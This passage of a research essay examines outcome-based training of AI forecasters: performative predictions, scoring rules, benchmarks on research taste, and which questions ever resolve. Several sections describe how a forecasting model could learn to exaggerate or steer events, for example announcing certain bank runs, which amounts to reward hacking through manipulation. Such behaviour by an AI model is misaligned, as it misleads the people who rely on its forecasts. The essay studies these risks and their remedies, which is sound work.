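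Boeken and colleagues give an example in which no forecast is correct. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. High forecasts therefore lead to few cases and low forecasts lead to many, so a model retrained after each round would switch between 0% and 100% forever.

A stable forecast can also score poorly on the trainer's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes an example in which retraining settles on the worst-scoring predictor when the predictor's influence on outcomes is in a middle range. The bank's 50% forecast is another such case. It is stable because each extra point in the forecast raises the chance of a run by less than one point, and it scores worst because that increase is more than half a point.

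A self-consistent forecast may also be uninformative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can shape events and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, but questions whether such predictors are valuable. The newspaper's 50% forecast would pass any calibration check but give depositors very little information.

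### When the best-scoring report is nearly honest

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better formula could remove the conflict. They counted a forecast as honest if it was self-consistent, and proved that at least one such forecast exists whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. But for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast doesn't earn the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at 0% or 100%.

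The paper's bank run example has three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under its formula for how depositors react, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which scores 0.054 and makes the actual chance of a run 94.6%. A forecaster trained to get the best score would therefore announce that a run is certain, even though an honest forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

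The error shrinks when the forecast has less influence. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring report can differ from the true chance by at most

L × |p − 50%|

where L is the largest number of points by which one extra point in the forecast can move the true chance. In the loan example, this gives 0.2 × 16.7 = 3.3 points, exactly the actual error. If L is 0.02, the error can't exceed one point, so influence this weak hardly matters for accuracy. The researchers also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and random, fairly strong influence, and found that errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

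For yes-or-no events, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report as close to the true chance as the trainer wants, if L has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A model trained this way might learn little about events whose chance is near 50%. They prove that every rule this accurate has the same flaw, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

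In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. Chan constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this problem in a model with audits.

The more practical solution is to change how the forecaster learns. If the trainer holds the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, as in retraining, the forecaster isn't rewarded for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such learning methods lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little weight.

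### Why backtests don't reward influence

In a backtest, the outcome is fixed before the model writes anything, so exaggeration only worsens the expected score.

Live training need not reward influence either, as long as nobody acts on the forecasts. Even if people do, GRPO gives some protection, because all the rollouts on a question share one outcome. Suppose seven rollouts forecast a 50% chance of a run on the bank, one forecasts 90%, and the newspaper publishes one of the eight at random. If it publishes the 90% forecast, the chance of a run rises to 82%, and that rollout's Brier score is better than the others' by 0.096 on average. But seven times out of eight it publishes a 50% forecast, and the 90% rollout's score is then worse by 0.16 on average. Overall, the exaggerated forecast scores worse by an average of 0.128.

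This protection disappears if every rollout has its own outcome. An app might tell each user their chance of sticking to an exercise plan, and users might react as strongly as the depositors do. Each user can hear only one forecast, so the trainer would have to compare rollouts across similar users. A forecast of 90% would then average 0.154 and an honest 50% would average 0.25, so training would favor the exaggeration.

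The incentive can also return after training. If a developer releases two versions of a model and keeps the one that scores better after release, the version that tells newspapers 0% or 100% beats the honest one by 0.15. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore rules out choosing between saved versions of a model by their errors after release, and uses only measures calculated from fixed data.

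*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI maximizing its accuracy over a long period might try to make the world more predictable. Most forecasting methods avoid this incentive by scoring each forecast separately.

### Could a model learn the habit anyway?

*Joint Scoring Rules* describes several ways a model might come to exploit its influence without being rewarded for it in training. The most relevant to backtests is generalization. A model could learn from past events to search for whichever answer will score best. That search produces honest forecasts for past events, but it produces forecasts of 0% or 100% once the model predicts that people will act on its answer.

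This is more plausible because Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend more on what it believes the grader rewards. A capable model also might not need practice. A commenter in the discussion *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* argues that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling prophecies exist.

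Bengio and colleagues make the opposite case. To cause serious harm through its forecasts, a model would usually have to make many errors that all point the same way. Among all the predictors that fit the training data equally well, very few would make that particular set of errors, and training on fixed data has no direct reason to pick them out. They prove that the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most

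C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C is how much training can raise that share by accident.

The proof is reassuring only if the two numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but measure neither. The proof also applies to a proposed design that records ordinary text as claims people made, so that the model explains those claims instead of imitating them. Today's AI forecasters start from ordinary language models, which the researchers think may pick up human drives from imitating text. The argument covers only harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones, but one exaggerated forecast could be enough to start a bank run.

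No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model trained on outcomes learns to steer the events it forecasts. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 come close. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied a "performative loop", but the loop consisted of models retrained on their own output, and the researchers measured bias. The study by Chandak and colleagues, whose model often answered "Unknown", is more relevant. That model couldn't change any event, but its answer determined which claim it was scored on, and that claim was often easy to predict.

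These findings suggest that a model trained only on backtests is unlikely to manipulate events by habit, but that live rewards could teach it to. A toy experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules* supports the concern about live rewards. Small neural networks (not language models) forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, and training gave them credit for their effect on the user's choice. They became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate across all eight, and the user's results stopped improving. Training the networks on historical data first made no major difference. If language models behave similarly, developers can't rely on earlier backtests to keep a model honest during live training that rewards influence.

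### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to hide a random sample of forecasts, say 5%, until the events are over, and train the model only on those. Researchers call such a system a counterfactual oracle. The model can't raise its score by influencing people, because nobody sees the scored forecasts in time to act on them.

This wastes 95% of the outcomes, and it trains the model to predict what happens when no forecast is published. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% without a published forecast. The model learns to forecast 10%, but once the newspaper prints that number, the chance rises to 18%. Training on past events has the same flaw. The error grows with how strongly people react, so it is largest for the forecasts they take most seriously.

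Conditional forecasts state what would happen under each possible reaction. In the Covid-19 example, a model can forecast many cases without social distancing and few cases with it, and both statements remain true whatever the policymakers decide. But conditional forecasts bring back the incentive to misreport what would happen under options that nobody tries, and Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule removes this incentive for every way people might react. The conditions also have to cover everything the forecast could change. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to choose without specifying what to order, so a forecaster could still influence the choice of dish.

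Boeken and colleagues also propose subtracting an estimate of the event's unpredictability from the score, so that only the forecast's error counts. If the model gives the same forecast p for n similar events and a share s of them happen, the penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

On average, this penalty equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. In the bank example, it is 0 for publishing 50% and 0.01 for publishing 0% or 100%, so the honest forecast gets the lower penalty. But the formula needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, so it can't be used for an election or any other event that happens only once. It needs many more outcomes to be useful. With ten banks, chance typically shifts the honest forecaster's penalty by about 0.04, four times the difference that the trainer is trying to detect.

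The zero-sum competition from *Joint Scoring Rules* also removes the reward for influence, because making an event more predictable helps both forecasters equally. In the toy experiment, networks trained this way didn't learn to manipulate the user. Competition also removed manipulation from networks that had already learned it. When the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of a network, competition did this faster and more completely than withholding credit for influence, which is similar to training on past events. Nobody has shown that this works with real events.

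Bengio and colleagues would instead have the predictor estimate what happens after each possible announcement. If the newspaper published 30%, the chance of a run would be 34%, so 30% is not self-consistent. Software can search for a self-consistent number without rewarding the model for finding it. However, backtests include few cases in which the model's own forecasts changed what people did, so a model trained on them may estimate those reactions poorly. When several numbers are self-consistent, as 10%, 60% and 90% are in the newspaper example, Bengio and colleagues would choose among them using explicit rules that people can audit. For a bank run, the rule could be to publish the lowest number.

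## Which tasks ever resolve

A newspaper that forecasts a bank run can at least find out later whether the run happened. Nobody can find out in the same way whether a poem is good, or how rich a country would be if it had never imposed a tariff. A trainer can use outcomes as rewards only for questions that resolve, and five questions, asked in this order, help to pick those out:

1. Is there an event that would settle the matter, at least in principle?
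2. Can people agree beforehand on the criteria?
3. Will it happen soon enough, and do similar events happen often enough to learn from?
4. Can someone observe it?
5. Would it have come out the same whoever answered the question, and whatever they answered?

A task with no later outcome cannot be scored. Other obstacles to scoring sometimes have remedies, such as narrower wording, proxy outcomes, randomized trials, and keeping forecasts hidden until the event is over.

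| Task | Main obstacle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | None | A gauge gives the answer within a day, at thousands of places, and forecasts don't move clouds. |
| Forecasting an election | Few cases | The count is public, but national elections are years apart. A widely read forecast might also affect turnout. |
| Forecasting a court ruling | Few, if the case ends in time | The judgment settles what the court decided. It doesn't settle whether the court was right. |
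| Predicting whether a project will keep a code change | Few | "Still in the code after 90 days" is easy to check. If the model also writes the change, a persuasive description could sway the reviewers. |
| Making a diagnosis | Often nobody learns the answer | A biopsy settles some cases, but many patients recover without anyone finding the cause. |
| Recommending a treatment | Nobody sees the alternative | The same patient can't take both treatments from the same starting point. Trials give averages. |
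| Giving career advice | No agreed criteria | People want different things from work, and the job they take may change what they want. |
| Estimating a policy's effect compared with not adopting it | Nobody sees the alternative | The country either adopts the policy or doesn't. |
| Forecasting human extinction | No usable cases | Nobody would be left to record a yes, so a model that always answered 0% would have a perfect record. |
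| Judging a poem's merit | No settling event | Sales and prizes settle how many people bought it and what a jury chose. |
| Judging a moral claim | No settling event | A vote or a law settles what people believe or permit. |

The test applies to individual questions rather than whole fields, because medicine and research each contain some questions that resolve overnight and others that never resolve.

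### Research judgement that an experiment can settle

An experiment can produce a result within hours, even though the importance of a discovery may take decades to become clear. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses such quick results to measure how well AI models choose experiments. It has eight tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data and training language models. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result, which the model uses to plan the next experiment. Each attempt gets 40 hours of processor time. The final score comes from test data that the model never sees, so how clever a plan sounds doesn't affect it.

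At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same scores with less than half the processor time.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The drops are not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had worked with the scores visible, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. But most researchers have to invent their own measure of progress, so the version with hidden scoring is probably closer to ordinary research.

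The same experiments also supply forecasting questions that resolve very quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and the results of earlier ones. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from guessing that each score will equal the last one and an estimate of the error that random variation makes unavoidable. A trainer could reward such predictions with hardly any waiting.

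The tasks don't measure whether a model can pick problems worth working on, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. An experiment can show which method scores higher, but not whether the score was worth improving.

### When the measure resolves but misses the point

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to measure how well research problems were chosen. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, and trained a judge model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of their best judge from 69.7% to 82.7%, and the judge did about as well on papers from 2025, after the training period. Training also raised its accuracy in picking which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference,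 had received higher review scores, from 76.8% to 88.5%.

A smaller judge then rewarded another model for proposing research ideas. That model read a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Three leading language models, voting by majority, chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers used a judge that had not been trained on citations, the resulting model still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the researchers acknowledge that the votes may not reflect real impact.

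A citation count settles how often other papers cite a paper, but not how good it is. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that researchers also cite work to criticize it or as routine background. Academics who define research quality usually choose rigor, originality and significance instead. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, treats later citations only as a proxy for quality, because well-known authors may attract them through visibility and connections.

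The size of the mismatch varies by field. *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (2024) cites British data on how citations correlate with expert ratings of the same articles. The correlation is 0.1 to 0.3 in the humanities and social sciences, and 0.3 to 0.5 in medicine, the life sciences and engineering. If both measures follow a bell curve and their correlation is r, the chance that the more cited of two random papers also has the higher rating is

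1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This gives 53% for a correlation of 0.1, 60% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.5, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The percentage should be higher for pairs with a large gap in citations, like those in the training set of Tong and colleagues, than for random pairs.

Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) finds a weak correlation between citations and review scores at most conferences and almost none at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. It concludes that neither is a definitive measure of quality. The correlation may be weak partly because papers in popular fields attract more citations regardless of their quality.

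Rewarding a model for predicted citations could widen the gap between citations and quality, because the model can get more reward by moving to crowded topics. In one published example, the judge correctly favored a paper on an optimization algorithm, partly because such algorithms stay in use while methods for generating training data change quickly. That is a good reason to expect citations, but it is unrelated to whether the paper's results are correct.

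### Questions with a true answer that nobody will learn

A question that never resolves may still have a true answer. At noon on 1 March 1200, it was either raining on the site of present-day Chicago or it wasn't, but nobody kept a record.

A conditional question also fails to resolve if its condition isn't met. Suppose somebody had asked in January 2026 whether Indian exports to the United States would fall by a fifth by June if the 50% tariff was still in force on 1 March. The February deal meant that the condition failed, so a resolver would have to annul the question. A forecaster who had studied the exporters' contracts could still have given a much better answer than one who guessed, but nobody can now use the result to compare them.

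The exporter's unanswered question, whether the buyer would have canceled during a wait, is similar. The buyer's contract and finances might make the answer nearly certain. Other counterfactual questions are less definite. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about how an untossed fair coin would have landed. Even so, 50% is a better estimate of the probability of heads than 90%, because the coin's shape and the way people toss coins determine the chance.

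Moral claims are more disputed. Some philosophers think they can be true whatever anyone believes, and others think they express attitudes or depend on a society's standards. If the first group is right, "eating meat is wrong" is either true or false, but no later event will show which. The resolvability test can't decide between these views, because no event would settle the claim under either one.

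Some unresolved questions have a factual answer that has been lost, so a developer would be wrong to treat them all as matters of opinion. Evidence still bears on lost answers, and some are later recovered. For example, lake sediments might show that the spring of 1200 was unusually wet around Chicago, which should raise the probability that it rained there at noon on 1 March that year. Other unresolved questions have no factual answer, so there is no correct probability for a scoring rule to reward.

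### Agreement among raters

When no outcome is available, developers usually use people's judgements instead. How well this works depends partly on whether the raters agree, and they can disagree even about questions that resolve. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes two doctors in the same city who give identical patients different diagnoses. A later test may show which doctor was right, but no such test exists for two critics who disagree about a poem. Tasks therefore fall into four cases, depending on whether they resolve and whether raters agree.

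| | Example | Suggested reward |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves, raters agree | Whether a project will keep a code change that crashes the program | The outcome, or the raters' verdict if the outcome is slow and their record is good |
| Resolves, raters disagree | Whether the tariff on India would end by 1 March | The outcome |
| Doesn't resolve, raters agree | Whether cruelty for fun is wrong | The raters' verdict, with checks for shared mistakes |
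| Doesn't resolve, raters disagree | Whether eating meat is wrong | Accurate facts and a fair account of the arguments, with no reward for reaching a particular verdict |

Outcomes add the most information when raters disagree about a question that will resolve. In mid-January, a panel of trade experts might have disagreed about the tariff, and a reward based on their average opinion would have trained the model to predict that average. The deal later gave the trainer information that none of the experts had.

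Agreement among raters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can all make the same mistake. Doctors agreed for centuries that bloodletting helped patients with fevers. A developer can test raters on similar questions that do resolve before relying on them for questions that don't, though a good record on factual questions is little evidence of good judgement about values.

When raters disagree and no event will settle the matter, averaging their scores rewards the majority view, or a bland compromise, as though it were correct. A developer can instead state whose preferences the model should learn. *TIGER* (2026), for example, uses a reward model trained on one researcher's taste in research ideas. Another model first rewrites each idea in neutral language, so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise its score, and the system deducts points for ideas that repeat earlier work,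 would matter little or are incoherent. Such a reward can help that researcher, but no later event will correct their blind spots.

### Splitting a question into parts that resolve

A city deciding whether to build a bus lane can't wait for an event that shows whether the lane was "good". It can ask a model for the chance that buses will be at least 10% faster within a year, and for the chance that one in ten shops on the street will close. Both questions resolve. Suppose the forecasts are 70% and 40%. A resident who counts faster buses as worth 10 points and the closures as a loss of 10 gets

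0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 3

and supports the lane. A shopkeeper who counts the closures as a loss of 20 gets −1 and opposes it. They accept the same forecasts, and no outcome can settle which of them has the right weights.

The split also omits the comparison with not building the lane, which matters because some shops would have closed anyway. It leaves out any effect that nobody thought to list, such as quieter evenings or longer detours for ambulances.

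Another problem with distant events is estimating the links between the parts, such as how likely a crisis is to lead to nuclear war. A model could become excellent at forecasting warning signs and still be unable to estimate how much they matter.

Choosing the parts therefore also requires judgement. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests testing forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, including how much those forecasters think a given question would reveal about the larger issue. This provides a score sooner, but the score measures how well forecasters predict opinions rather than events.

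Splitting a question into parts does help when the whole question will resolve. Bosse and colleagues had a forecaster break questions into subquestions, which improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. This supports splitting as a way of thinking, but it doesn't show that good answers to the parts add up to a good verdict when the whole question never resolves.

A developer can also replace the task with one that has a checkable answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns open-ended tasks such as creative writing into a game in which one player is secretly a spy. Players get a higher reward for identifying the spy and for writing texts that attract fewer votes of suspicion. The program has a record of who the spy is, so it can score the guesses without a human rater. Skill at the game may improve a model's writing, but the reward measures only how well the model avoids suspicion and finds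 spies.

### What training on resolvable questions favors

Every filter that makes questions easier to resolve also changes what the model is trained on. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a forecasting system that writes its own training questions. The system is instructed to write objective questions with a 24-hour horizon. A system trained this way can learn a lot about predicting the next day's announcements without being trained to predict how an institution will change over ten years.

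Bosse and colleagues allowed longer horizons but kept only questions that a model was very confident software could resolve. Of the 1,499 remaining questions, 22.5% were about regulation and policy, the largest topic, while 10.0% were about court cases and 3.9% about space launches and their regulation. No topic covered family life, friendship or the quality of anyone's work. The researchers acknowledge that starting from news favors current affairs over science and technology.

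Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. But someone planning for a war or a new technology may get more from a good account of how events could unfold than from a forecast that gives only a name and a probability.

This tilts training towards events that are short, public and countable. If developers then use the model for advice, it may give too much weight to what it was trained to predict. For instance, its advice about a career change might focus on salaries and layoffs and neglect whether the person would enjoy the work. This is a plausible risk, but none of these studies tested for it.

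A narrow training set can still teach general skills. Paleka and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, an image collection with a disproportionate number of dog breeds. Models trained on it learned visual features useful for many other pictures. In 2025, the researchers saw little evidence that skill on forecasting tests generalizes the same way.

### Evidence of transfer

Most of the evidence since then concerns transfer from one set of resolvable questions to another. The models that Turtel and colleagues trained on machine-written questions also improved on Metaculus questions written by people. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model to forecast also improved its calibration on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test factual knowledge and reasoning. The questions in these tests aren't about the future, so the model had learned something general about how confident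 to be, but they all have known answers.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of related biology experiments and asked whether a further experiment, with its result hidden, supported a hypothesis. The questions covered how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants go with which human traits. Half of the hypotheses in each area were supported. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses by likelihood fairly well, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. The best model trained on the task, which learned from examples in all three areas, scored 0.177 (lower is better).

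The researchers then trained a model on two areas and tested it on the third. It kept between 26% and 70% of the full model's performance, depending on the area. The model stayed calibrated but lost the ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Even the calibration result may slightly overstate what transferred, because a model that had learned only that half of all hypotheses are supported would already have the right average in the new area.

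If the same holds for unresolvable questions, a trained model may express suitable uncertainty about them without being able to identify the better answer. That would still help discourage false confidence, but it would fall well short of good judgement.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on mathematics improves open-ended conversation. After they trained a small model on 5,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3%. Training on 5,000 chat prompts, with a reward model that imitates human preferences, gave a win rate of 61.2%. The resulting model also scored nearly as well as the first on a standard mathematics test (79.2% against 79.8%).

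Rewards for checkable answers improved open-ended answers, up to a plateau. However, a language model judged the conversations, so the test favors answers that such models rate highly. The chat-trained model was trained to score well with a similar judge, so its lead is good evidence that these judges prefer its answers but weaker evidence that its advice is better.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, has the same gap. Karger and colleagues designed it for questions that will never have a usable answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that these include conditionals, counterfactuals and distant events. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, reports that forecasters rewarded this way spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored on real outcomes. But the evidence that they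 were about as accurate comes from questions with known answers. In a second study, Karger and colleagues estimated something nobody could observe, so they could demonstrate the method but not show that the estimates were right.

More convincing evidence would come from questions that look unresolvable to the trainer but have answers somebody else can obtain. A developer could train one model on short public events and train a second on the same material without outcome rewards. Both would then answer three sets of questions:

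- What was the average effect of a treatment or policy in a randomized trial whose results are still unpublished?
- What will a sealed archive, a DNA test or a newly readable manuscript reveal about a disputed historical fact?
- How will slow changes turn out, at horizons of one, three and ten years?

The outcome-trained model would have to be both better calibrated and better at telling true answers from false ones. If its lead held steady as the questions became more private, more distant and less like the training set, it would be reasonable to expect some benefit on similar questions that never resolve. If its lead were smaller on three-year questions than on one-year questions, there would be little reason to expect any benefit on thirty-year questions.

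No such experiment can measure accuracy on questions that have no factual answer. Researchers could still test whether people who discuss a moral problem with the model end up with fewer factual errors, notice more of the considerations on each side, and stand by their conclusions a year later. A model could do well on all of these tests even if two careful people who used it still disagreed about whether to eat meat.
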